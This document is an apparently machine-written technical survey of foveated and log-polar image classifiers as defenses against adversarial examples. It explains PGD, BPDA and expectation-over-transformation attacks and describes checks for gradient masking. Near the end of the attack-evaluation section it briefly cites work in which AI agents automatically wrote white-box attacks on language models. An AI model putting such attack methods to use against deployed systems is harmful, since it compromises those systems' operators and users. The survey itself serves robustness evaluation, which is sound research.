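# Foveation, retinal sampling and log-polar transforms as defenses against adversarial examples

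## How the eye samples a scene, and how adversarial robustness is measured

In computer vision, foveation means processing an image so that it keeps fine detail near a chosen fixation point and loses some or all of it elsewhere. The word comes from the fovea, the small pit at the center of the human retina where vision is sharpest. Since about 2015, several research groups have built foveated image classifiers in the hope that they would resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The network may have classified the original image correctly, and it may assign high confidence to the wrong class.

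People seem largely immune to adversarial alterations, and human vision differs from a standard classifier in how it samples a scene. A classifier normally processes the whole image once, at a single resolution. The eye takes in fine detail at only one point, samples the rest of the scene coarsely, and moves that point several times a second. Classifiers that copy this behavior crop the image, warp it, map it to log-polar coordinates, blur everything away from the fixation point, or process a sequence of glances. Most of the experiments date from 2015 to 2023, and they use different images, measures and attack strengths.

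### From the retina to the visual cortex

Vision relies mainly on two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Cones operate in daylight and provide color vision and fine detail, while rods operate in dim light and do not distinguish colors. Curcio, Sloan and colleagues (1990), in *Human photoreceptor topography*, mapped both kinds in eight human retinas and found an average of 4.6 million cones and 92 million rods per retina. Cone density peaks at the center of the retina, at about 199,000 per square millimeter, and falls to roughly a tenth of that one millimeter away. The central 0.35 mm contains no rods.

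Vision scientists usually express distances on the retina as angles at the eye. A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees, and the rod-free zone covers 1.25. A point's eccentricity is its distance from the fixation point, measured in degrees for an eye and often in pixels for a classifier. In *In Vivo Cone Photoreceptor Topography of the Human Foveola*, Ameln, Witten and colleagues (2025) photographed the cones of 30 living people with optics that correct for the eye's blur. Cone density had halved at 0.15 mm from the center, or about half a degree, so the densest sampling covers a patch roughly one degree across.

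The wiring behind the cones makes the decline steeper. In the fovea, each cone has a nearly exclusive connection to the brain, but farther out, many cones share one retinal ganglion cell, the type of cell whose fibers form the optic nerve. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001) report in their textbook account, *Anatomical Distribution of Rods and Cones*, that acuity falls by 75 percent just 6 degrees from the line of sight. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) found a more gradual decline in *Resolution limit of the eye*. They had 18 observers look at fine patterns on a display that slid toward and away from them to vary the resolution continuously. For black-and-white patterns, the limit was 94 pixels per degree at the center of gaze and 2.3 times lower at 10 degrees. The two figures probably differ because noticing that a fine pattern is present is easier than reading a letter.

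Color resolution drops faster. In the same experiment, the limit fell by a factor of 4.9 for red-green patterns and 4.8 for yellow-violet ones over those 10 degrees. The periphery lacks fine color detail, but it is not close to color-blind. *Peripheral Color Demo* (Tyler, 2015) was made to correct that belief, using arrays of colored disks that still look vivid if they grow with eccentricity. This matters for classifiers that turn the outer part of an image gray, because the eye still sees color there.

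Signals from the retina enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Each neuron there has a receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its response. Receptive fields widen with eccentricity. Brain scans of monkeys in *Population receptive fields in nonhuman primates from whole-brain fMRI and large-scale neurophysiology* show this in every brain area with plenty of usable data, and the widening is steeper in areas later in the processing chain. V1 neurons also have a range of receptive-field sizes at any one eccentricity. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) built this feature into one of their classifiers in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*.

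V1 lays out the visual field as a map, in which neighboring points of a scene activate neighboring patches of cortex, but the map gives the center far more room than the periphery. Cortical magnification, M, is the number of millimeters of V1 that serve one degree of the visual field. Horton and Hoyt (1991), in *The representation of the visual field in human striate cortex*, revised the accepted map by comparing scans of patients who had damage to this part of the brain with the blind regions in the same patients' vision. The older map had allotted too little cortex to central vision. Their formula, with E for eccentricity in degrees, is

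$$M = \frac{17.3}{E + 0.75}\ \text{mm per degree}$$

At the fixation point E is 0, so M is 17.3/0.75, or about 23 mm per degree. At 10 degrees M is 17.3/10.75, or about 1.6 mm per degree. A degree at the center therefore gets about 14 times the length of cortex that a degree at 10 degrees gets. Squaring that ratio gives about 200 times the area per square degree. *Mapping human visual contrast sensitivity and vision loss across the visual field* (Chow-Wing-Bom, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) gives the integral of the formula, which implies that the central 10 degrees take up about 45 percent of V1 if the map extends to 90 degrees.

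Later brain imaging agrees well with the formula outside the fovea and less closely inside it. *Unpacking the V1 map* (Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports constants of 17.9 and 1.2 from 40 people, in place of 17.3 and 0.75. Both versions give 1.6 mm per degree at 10 degrees, but at the fixation point the newer one gives 15 instead of 23. Its data begin about 1.5 degrees out, so the central value is an extrapolation. Chow-Wing-Bom and colleagues kept the 0.75 and got 15.0 for the left hemisphere and 16.0 for the right, in place of 17.3. The formula also averages over directions. In the 163 people analyzed in *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance* (Benson, Kupers and colleagues, 2021), V1 had about 80 percent more surface for a narrow wedge around the horizontal than for one around the vertical. For building classifiers, the general shape matters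 most. M falls roughly as one over eccentricity, so distance along the cortex grows roughly with the logarithm of eccentricity, and log-polar mapping copies this relation.

Because the eye's sharp region is so small, the eye has to keep moving. Humans make two to three saccades, or rapid shifts of gaze, every second and hold their gaze on a point for 200 to 300 milliseconds between them, according to Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2024) in *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*. These are averages, and fixations can last a second or more when someone reads an eye chart, according to Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues (2025) in *The visual system does not operate like a camera*. The saccade itself takes tens of milliseconds, and the eye drifts even during a fixation, so the image on the retina is never still. Foveated classifiers simplify this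 a great deal. Reddy and colleagues, for example, process each still image from five fixation points and average the results.

### How an attack works

Suppose a network classifies an image x correctly. An attacker looks for a perturbation, a set of changes to the pixel values, that makes the network give a wrong answer. The size of the perturbation, usually measured with a norm, must stay within a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An L2 or L1 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot if the others stay nearly the same.

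The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the network's loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss, which tells the attacker how much a change in each pixel would raise it. In the L-infinity version each step is

$$x_i = \text{CLIP}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_{i-1} + \lambda\,\text{SIGN}(\nabla_x L)\big), \quad x_0 = x$$

At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount λ, whichever raises the loss. The CLIP operation then keeps each value within ε of the original. Reddy and colleagues mostly used five steps with λ equal to a third of ε. Three steps can move a pixel to the ε limit, and the other two let the attack search along that limit. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for one particular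 wrong label.

PGD's fixed step size can make the attack overshoot if it is too large or fall short if it is too small. APGD, the automatic version, monitors the loss, shortens the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, ran APGD for 25 steps on each image and found that more steps lowered accuracy only minimally.

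PGD and APGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot compute them, and instead either queries the model many times and uses its outputs or prepares adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. White-box access should make the attacker stronger. When it doesn't, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding the pixel values masks gradients because the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Making a new random choice at every run also masks them, because the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.

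Both problems can arise with foveated classifiers, because they resample the image before it reaches the network, and some choose the fixation point at random or with a separate network. An attacker who ignores the resampling computes the wrong gradients. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by passing the gradient through their sampling step. Shah and colleagues also tested a baseline that randomly rotates, shifts and shears the image, and they fixed its random seed during the attack. Attacks like these, designed around the defense being tested, are called adaptive attacks. Against a random transformation, the usual adaptive method is to optimize the average loss over many random draws.

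Some quick checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as much damage as one that takes a single big step, and a white-box attack should do more damage than a black-box one. An attack with a large enough budget should also reduce accuracy to zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. Reddy and colleagues' foveated models pass this last check on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, where their accuracy falls to about 0 percent at a budget of 0.05. Passing these checks does not prove that the attack was as strong as possible.

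Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a network gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and the attack flips 500 of those, its robust accuracy is 40 percent. Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on clean images. The measured value is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, since a better attack might have flipped more images.

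Most papers compare their defense with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Running a small attack at each step means that training takes much more computation. The network also tends to lose accuracy on clean images, about 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in a result that Reddy and colleagues cite, and it is best protected against the kind of attack used in training. Even so, both Reddy and colleagues and Shah and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were more accurate under attack than their own foveated models.

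### Budgets and class counts

Papers state L-infinity budgets either as decimals, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or as fractions of 255, the highest value in an 8-bit image. One step on the 8-bit scale is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| L-infinity budget | In 255ths | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 0.5 | smallest budget in Shah and colleagues |
| 0.004 | about 1 | middle budget in Shah and colleagues |
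| 0.008 | about 2 | largest budget in Shah and colleagues |
| 0.016 | about 4 | common benchmark on ImageNet |
| 0.02 | about 5 | upper end of the range where Reddy and colleagues report gains |
| 0.031 | about 8 | common benchmark on CIFAR-10 |

A defense that looks strong at a budget of 0.004 has been tested at a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget and an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The smallest budget in the table is half a gray level, a change too small for an 8-bit image file to store.

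L2 budgets need more care because they depend on the size of the image. Changing every value by 0.004 in a 224 by 224 color image produces an L2 norm of about 1.55. The same change to a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image produces about 0.22. An L2 budget of 1 is therefore small for the larger image but large for the CIFAR-10 image.

The number of classes affects measured robustness at least as much as the perturbation budget does. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including similar ones such as the mud turtle and the leatherback turtle, and an attack succeeds if it moves an image into any of the 999 wrong classes. Reddy and colleagues hand-picked ten ImageNet classes of visually distinct natural objects. Their ordinary network, without foveation, scored 89.4 percent on clean images of those ten classes, 76.8 percent on a hundred classes and 59.5 percent on all thousand, so the upper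 limit on robust accuracy fell as classes were added, even without an attack.

Shah and colleagues tested one defense, which blurs and desaturates the periphery, on four datasets at the same L-infinity budget of 0.004. It kept 77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 70 percent on ten classes of the Ecoset collection, 26 percent on all 565 Ecoset classes and 18 percent on ImageNet. The two Ecoset results are the most directly comparable because they share an image collection and a network architecture. Accuracy was 44 points lower on the full set, even though it had about 30 times as many training images. A defense with 70 percent accuracy on ten classes may therefore well be weaker than one with 30 percent on a thousand.

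### The hypothesis

Reddy and colleagues note that human vision appears robust to small perturbations, and propose that the uneven sampling of the retina and the range of receptive-field sizes in V1 contribute to this. Shah and colleagues put more weight on experience, arguing that a lifetime of seeing most of the world in low fidelity teaches the visual system to disregard fine textures and high-frequency patterns, which attacks exploit. Putting retinal sampling in front of an existing network should help if the sampling itself provides the robustness, but if the robustness comes from experience, the network has to train on foveated images.

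The premise that people resist adversarial examples also deserves some caution. White-box attacks compute adversarial examples from a network's gradients. Nobody can compute the gradients of the human visual system, so people have never faced such an attack. Reddy and colleagues cite work in which a model of retinal sampling helped produce images that mislead people who see them only briefly.

They also consider the outcome scientifically important. Success would support the view that artificial networks are good models of primate vision. If no such modification achieves human-level robustness, that could be a reason to reject all feedforward networks as models of primate vision. Both the engineering and the science depend on whether uneven sampling reduces the effect of small perturbations, and whether it still does so when the attacker knows the sampling transform and the fixation point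 and computes gradients through them.

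## How resampling changes a small perturbation, and how an attacker allows for it

When a classifier crops, warps or blurs an image, each value that reaches its network is a weighted average of the original pixels. If the network is roughly linear, we can use this to calculate how the transform changes a small perturbation, which gives a limit on how much the transform can weaken an attack. An attacker can use the same equations to get around the transform.

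### A limit on what the transform can do

The pixel values of the image form a list x. The network receives the samples z = Sx, where S is a matrix with one row for each sample and one column for each pixel. S_ij is the weight of pixel j in sample i. No weight is negative, and every row sums to one. In a crop, each row contains a single 1. Bilinear interpolation spreads the weight over the four nearest pixels, and a blur spreads it over many more. Turning part of an image gray also has this form, since a gray value is a weighted average of three color values. Bicubic interpolation does not quite have this form, because some of its weights are negative, so it can slightly amplify a perturbation.

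Now suppose that the network is linear near this image. A logit, which is the network's score for one class before it converts scores to probabilities, then changes by a fixed amount w_i for each unit of change in sample i. A perturbation δ of the pixels changes the samples by Sδ and the logit by

$$w^\top S\,\delta = (S^\top w)^\top \delta$$

Each entry of Sᵀw is the total effect of one pixel on the logit, through all the samples it feeds. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can move every pixel by up to ε, and does best by moving each one the full distance in the direction that its entry indicates. The largest possible change is therefore

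$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (S^\top w)^\top \delta = \epsilon\,\|S^\top w\|_1$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the same result for a network without a transform, where Sᵀw is w, and noted that the change in the logit grows with the number of inputs. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so a budget of 0.004 can move the logit by about 600 times the average size of a weight.

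The transform can never increase this total:

$$\|S^\top w\|_1 = \sum_j \Big|\sum_i S_{ij} w_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_j \sum_i S_{ij}\,|w_i| = \sum_i |w_i| = \|w\|_1$$

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the next step follows because each row sums to one. The two sides are equal when, for every pixel, the nonzero weights of the samples it contributes to all have the same sign. If a pixel raises the logit through one sample and lowers it through another, the two effects partly cancel. If w is fixed, this cancellation is the only protection a transform can give against an L-infinity attack.

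A tiny example shows how fragile the protection is. Take an image of two pixels and copy each pixel into two samples, as a warp does where it magnifies the area around the fixation point:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If w = (1, −1, 1, −1), each pixel raises the logit through one copy and lowers it by the same amount through the other, so Sᵀw is (0, 0) and no perturbation changes the logit. If the developer retrains the network behind the same transform and w becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), Sᵀw is (2, −2). The attacker can then raise the first pixel by ε and lower the second by ε, which raises the logit by the full 4ε.

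Any developer would retrain the network, because the original weights are useless here. When Sᵀw is zero, the logit is the same for every image, so the transform removes the effect of the image along with that of the perturbation. Real transforms do this only in part. A network trained on ordinary images relies on some fine patterns that the transform scrambles, so it becomes less accurate on clean images and harder to attack. Training it on transformed images restores the accuracy, but the network then learns features that survive the transform, which an attacker can also use.

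A fixed transform therefore does not guarantee robustness by itself, because robustness depends on which features the network learns behind it. Retraining could in principle shrink Sᵀw and make the network truly harder to attack. Adversarial training aims at this directly. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small budgets, training on L-infinity attacks amounts to adding a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient.

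Researchers disagree about how far to trust the linear analysis. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that networks are vulnerable because they are so nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behavior even within a small perturbation, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that gradient size predicted the vulnerability of their CIFAR-10 networks very closely. Both findings can be true if a network switches between many linear pieces with similar slopes. PGD also handles changes in slope, since it recomputes the gradient at every step. The linear analysis is therefore a reasonable guide at small budgets, and the cropping defense in the next section relies on a similar assumption.

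### Averaging pixels or reading just one

The L-infinity result has counterparts for other norms. In a linear model, the best perturbation with an L2 budget of ε moves the logit by ε times the L2 norm of Sᵀw, and the best one with an L1 budget of ε moves it by ε times the largest absolute entry of Sᵀw. The shape of the best perturbation also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the general formula, in which the best L1 perturbation puts the whole budget on the pixel or pixels with the largest effect.

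These rules distinguish a transform that averages n pixels into one sample from a transform that reads a single pixel. The table shows the smallest perturbation that shifts the sample by c.

| Norm | Reading one pixel | Averaging n pixels | Averaging 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | c | c | c |
| L2 | c | c√n | 4c |
| L1 | c | cn | 16c |

To raise the average of n pixels by c, the attacker can raise every pixel by c. The L-infinity norm of this change is c, the same as for raising a single pixel by c. Its L2 norm is c√n. The L1 norm is cn however the attacker divides the change among the pixels. Averaging should therefore help against L2 and L1 attacks and do little against L-infinity attacks.

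Reddy and colleagues found the opposite order. Compared with the best ordinary network, their foveated models gained most under L-infinity attacks, less under L2 and least under L1. Averaging is therefore unlikely to be the main source of their gains. The two-pixel example suggests a possible reason for the order, but this is a guess, partly because budgets in different norms are hard to compare. With w = (1, 1, −1, −1), the L2 norm of Sᵀw is about 2.8, compared with 2 for w, and the largest entry is 2 instead of 1. A pixel that feeds several samples counts several times, and an L2 or L1 attacker can concentrate the budget there. In Reddy and colleagues' multi-scale model, the pixels nearest the fixation point appear in all four crops.

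Sampling single pixels without smoothing is the weakest choice where samples are sparse, as they are far from the fixation point. If the transform reads one pixel from every 4 by 4 block, an attacker can shift every sample by c while altering only one pixel in 16. This perturbation has a quarter of the L2 norm and a sixteenth of the L1 norm of one that alters every pixel by c. Bilinear interpolation helps only a little, because each sample uses at most four neighboring pixels and ignores the others in the gap between samples.

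Fine patterns can also get through when the transform samples pixels without averaging them. If neighboring pixels alternate between +c and −c, averaging 4 by 4 blocks removes the pattern, but reading every fourth pixel can return +c every time, which turns the pattern into a uniform shift. This is aliasing, and the usual remedy is to blur the image before sampling it. Blurring stops fine perturbations designed for some other network, but an L-infinity attacker who knows the transform can raise or lower whole blocks of pixels, which averaging leaves intact.

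Overlapping averages restrict even this attacker. With a Gaussian blur, neighboring samples share many pixels, so the attacker cannot push one sample up by ε and the next one down by ε. This makes a network that relies on differences between neighboring samples harder to attack. Again, this holds only until retraining shifts the network's weights toward coarser patterns.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied a similar contrast inside networks, which often shrink an image in stages. Some networks average blocks of values, and others use strided convolution, which applies a learned filter at every second position or so. At random initial weights, averaging over blocks of *a* inputs shrinks the gradient's L2 norm by a factor of √*a*, while strided convolution does not shrink it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging improved robustness, but by less than the theory predicted.

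They also compared shrinking images with adversarial training, using about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels in 12 classes. Adversarial training on the full-size images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the same training on shrunken ones. Lowering resolution everywhere was therefore a poor substitute for teaching the network which details to ignore. Foveated models lower resolution only in some places, so this result may not apply to them.

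### Computing gradients through the transform

To attack a foveated classifier, a white-box attacker needs only one addition to PGD. The attacker computes the samples z = Sx, runs the network and uses backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients layer by layer, to find how the loss depends on each sample. The chain rule then gives the gradient for each pixel:

$$\nabla_x L = S^\top \nabla_z L$$

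The gradient at each pixel is the sum of the gradients at all the samples that use it, each multiplied by the pixel's weight in that sample. If the transform is written as a layer of the network, standard deep-learning software computes this sum automatically.

An attack that leaves out S is too weak, because it relies on patterns that the transform may remove. Adding an L-infinity perturbation directly to the samples makes the attack too strong, because the attacker can then push neighboring samples in opposite directions even when they share pixels, so the budget should apply to the original image.

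In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend as a general rule that if a defense is differentiable from end to end, an attacker should target all of it, including the preprocessing. They reexamined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one with well-known tools, although nearly all of the original papers had reported an adaptive attack. One common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

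Some transforms include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding the samples to whole gray levels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense unchanged in the forward pass, but computes gradients as if the step were a smooth function with similar outputs. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually points in a useful direction. Using the smooth function in the forward pass as well works far less well or fails completely, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

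If the awkward step returns almost the same values it received, the replacement can be the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged. This special case is the straight-through estimator. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software toolbox for attacks, sets it up in one line of code. The identity can't replace a whole warp or crop, because a warped image doesn't match the original pixel by pixel. The attacker would use the identity for the rounding and keep Sᵀ for the resampling.

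Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA on a defense called thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The attack in the defense's original evaluation left it with 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Replacing the sharp thresholds with ramps in the gradient calculation reduced accuracy to 1 percent at half that budget. Seven of the nine defenses they examined relied on unusable gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

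### Random fixation points

A model that picks its fixation point at random uses a different matrix S_p for each point p. The method of attacking the average loss over many random draws is called expectation over transformation, or EOT, and comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. At each step, the attacker draws m fixation points and averages their gradients:

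$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[L(S_p x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\nabla_x L(S_p x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{p_j}^\top\,\nabla_z L(S_{p_j}x)$$

The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the average gradient and draws new fixation points for the next step. If a model always averages over the same few fixation points, as Reddy and colleagues' models do with five, the attacker doesn't need to sample and can compute the gradient of that average directly.

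The linear analysis also shows that random fixation could give real protection when increasing the same pixel's value raises the logit from one fixation point and lowers it from another. If w_p is the network's weight vector at fixation point p, the largest change an attacker can make to the average logit is ε times the L1 norm of the average of S_pᵀw_p. This is at most the average of the changes the attacker could achieve by targeting each point separately, and it is smaller when pixels have these opposing effects.

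A single perturbation often works across many views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* tested perturbed photographs under random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, a standard ImageNet network assigned the attacker's target class to 96.4 percent of the transformed images. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial texture, which the network labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints. Covering a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, so random fixation may still force the attacker to change the image more.

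Processing an image at several scales doesn't force the attacker to compromise much either. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) made single perturbations that each caused three different chosen errors, depending on whether the image was shown at about half size, full size or one and a half times full size. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the success rates were 87, 99 and nearly 100 percent. The networks were undefended, but the result suggests that one perturbation can contain a separate attack for each scale.

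With too few samples, the average gradient is noisy, and the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, m. An L-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so noise may move a pixel with a small average effect the wrong way. This weakens the attack and makes the defense look stronger than it is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested different values of m on a defense that combines random changes with several image resolutions. The attack improved up to about 100 samples per step, with no consistent gain beyond that.

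An attack can also understate a defense's weakness if it reuses the same few random samples. One defense that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined randomly resized the image and added a border, which moves the object much as a new fixation point would. Its designers attacked it with a small fixed set of random patterns and measured 32.8 percent accuracy, but the perturbation had overfitted to those patterns. Drawing new patterns at each step reduced accuracy to zero at the same perturbation budget.

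Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measured an attack's computation as the number of steps times the number of samples per step, and found that EOT was often unnecessary. They retested five random defenses that earlier researchers had broken using between 4,000 and 100,000 gradient computations per attack. Ordinary PGD with one sample per step succeeded against at least 96 percent of images in every case, and for the resizing defense it needed 200 computations instead of 30,000. With small steps, PGD averages over the randomness across steps. EOT helped when the randomness was strong. Against heavy random noise, 100 steps with 10 samples each succeeded 40.3 percent of the time, compared with 34.8 percent for 1,000 steps with one sample each.

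They also found the pattern of the two-pixel example in random defenses. A network loses accuracy on randomly transformed images if it wasn't trained on them, so developers include them in training. The defense weakens as the network learns to give the same answer regardless of the transformation. On ten ImageNet classes, fine-tuning a network on images altered by a mixture of up to six random transformations raised its clean accuracy above 90 percent, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100 percent.

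Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with a one-dimensional problem. The values in two classes are normally distributed around +1 and −1, and the defense adds a random shift with a mean of +1. The table shows the results of their formulas for a perturbation budget of 0.5 and a shift with a standard deviation of 1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
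|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random shift looks helpful until voting cancels the effect. The last column uses all the images, whether or not the model classified them correctly before the attack, and there the random shift never helps. Similarly, a foveated model that makes more mistakes on clean images can look more robust if a paper reports the attack's success rate only on images the model classified correctly before the attack.

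### Fixation points that depend on the image

EOT works because the random choice doesn't depend on the image. Some models first examine the image and then decide where to look, often with a small separate network. The fixation point is then a function p(x), and the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla_x L = S_p^\top\,\nabla_z L \;+\; \Big(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial (S_p x)}{\partial p}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z L$$

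The added term measures how the perturbation moves the fixation point and how that movement changes the loss. An attacker who leaves it out assumes that the fixation point stays fixed. The perturbation may then fail because it moves the fixation point, or the attacker may miss an easy chance to move that point to an empty patch of background. Any errors the incomplete attack causes still count, but it may miss many others.

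The extra term can be hard to compute. Suppose the model fixates on p, the highest-scoring point on a map of scores. A tiny change to the image usually leaves p where it is, and a slightly larger one may make it jump. The derivative of p is therefore zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives the attacker a zero gradient for moving the gaze. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real model forward but computes the gradient as if p were the average of all positions, weighted by their scores.

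If the model draws its fixation point at random from probabilities π(p|x) that depend on the image, the average loss is the sum of π(p|x)L_p(x) over all points, where L_p is the loss at point p. Its gradient is

$$\sum_p \pi(p|x)\,\nabla_x L_p(x) + \sum_p L_p(x)\,\nabla_x \pi(p|x)$$

Plain EOT estimates only the left-hand sum. The attacker can use the right-hand sum to make damaging fixation points more likely. When there are only a few dozen possible points, the attacker can compute both sums exactly.

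The attacker may find it easier to avoid the fixation policy by using EOT to find a perturbation that works from every plausible fixation point, then testing it on the complete model. Zhang and colleagues similarly avoided a step that combined the answers of several layers and masked the gradients. They attacked a copy of the model that used a simple average instead, and the resulting images fooled the original more often than a direct attack did.

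### Checks for gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* includes the three quick checks for gradient masking described above and also recommends a random search within the perturbation budget. Failing a check points to a particular fault in the attack, though passing it doesn't rule out every problem.

| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
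| Many small steps against one large step, or against fewer small ones | The attack is getting stuck or its step size is wrong | Both attacks may be following the same useless gradient |
| White-box attack against black-box attack | The gradients mislead the attacker | The black-box attack may also be weak |
| Unlimited budget | The attack cannot optimize against the defense | Gradients may work over large distances and fail within a small budget |
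| Random search within the budget should not find errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient attack is missing nearby adversarial examples | Random changes rarely fool even undefended networks |

The black-box check could have exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding. With adversarial training added, the defense kept 80 percent accuracy against its authors' white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on another network cut accuracy to 67 percent. Reddy and colleagues' models pass the check on steps, since their advantage over the ordinary networks stayed about the same when the attack went from 5 to 20 steps. That makes a badly tuned attack less likely but doesn't rule out a problem with the gradients themselves.

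The defense that Zhang and colleagues tested passed one check for masked gradients even though its gradients were masked. An attack with no perturbation budget, starting from a blank image, produced recognizable pictures of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were sound. But the randomness and the way the model combined its outputs were masking them, and a better attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 percent at a budget of 8/255. Two other checks did reveal the problem. In one, a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes and became smoother once the team averaged over the randomness.

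The other was a unit test, which checks the attack instead of the defense. The tester retrains the network's final layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should succeed on every image, but this one succeeded on only 60 percent. The test is well suited to a foveated classifier because it includes the transform and the fixation policy, where the gradients are most likely to go wrong.

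Attacks can have errors too. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper overstated its attack's strength because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. They now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and using a separate program to check them against the original images and the defense. This check would also catch an attack on a foveated model that applied its budget to the samples instead of the pixels.

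Researchers disagree about how much of this work a program can do. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that strong adaptive attacks need careful tuning by hand for each defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which is mainly about language models, describes attacks on image classifiers in which a person writes some code for the particular defense and a simple algorithm such as PGD does the rest. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote, tested and revised their own white-box attacks on language models, and the results beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum test for any new defense. Most foveated classifiers predate such tools, and their designers usually tested them with a few standard attacks.

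## Cropping around the object and looking again

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) proposed one of the earliest foveation defenses. The method crops a region of the image, usually one that contains most of the object, enlarges the crop to the size the network expects and classifies the result. It copies only the way the eye looks at one part of a scene and then, if necessary, at another. It doesn't copy the eye's gradual loss of acuity, because the crop keeps full detail up to its edges and nothing beyond them.

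The network needs no retraining, because ordinary image classifiers already learn to recognize objects at many positions and sizes. Luo and colleagues thought that cropping around the object and resizing it could therefore weaken the perturbation while leaving the object recognizable.

### Why a crop might weaken an attack

If a network were linear everywhere, a perturbation would change a class's score by the same amount whatever image it was added to. Luo and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet by feeding in the perturbation alone and comparing the resulting score with the change the perturbation caused when added to the image. The two were unrelated. Close to the clean image, however, the score changed almost linearly as the perturbation grew.

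The position of the perturbation also mattered. Keeping only the part on the object did nearly as much damage as the whole perturbation, while keeping only the part on the background left accuracy about 40 points higher. They concluded that a network is locally linear in the regions where it recognizes an object, and may behave non-linearly elsewhere. They attributed this to the units most networks are built from, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. A recognized object, they argued, switches on many of these units, so the network responds linearly there.

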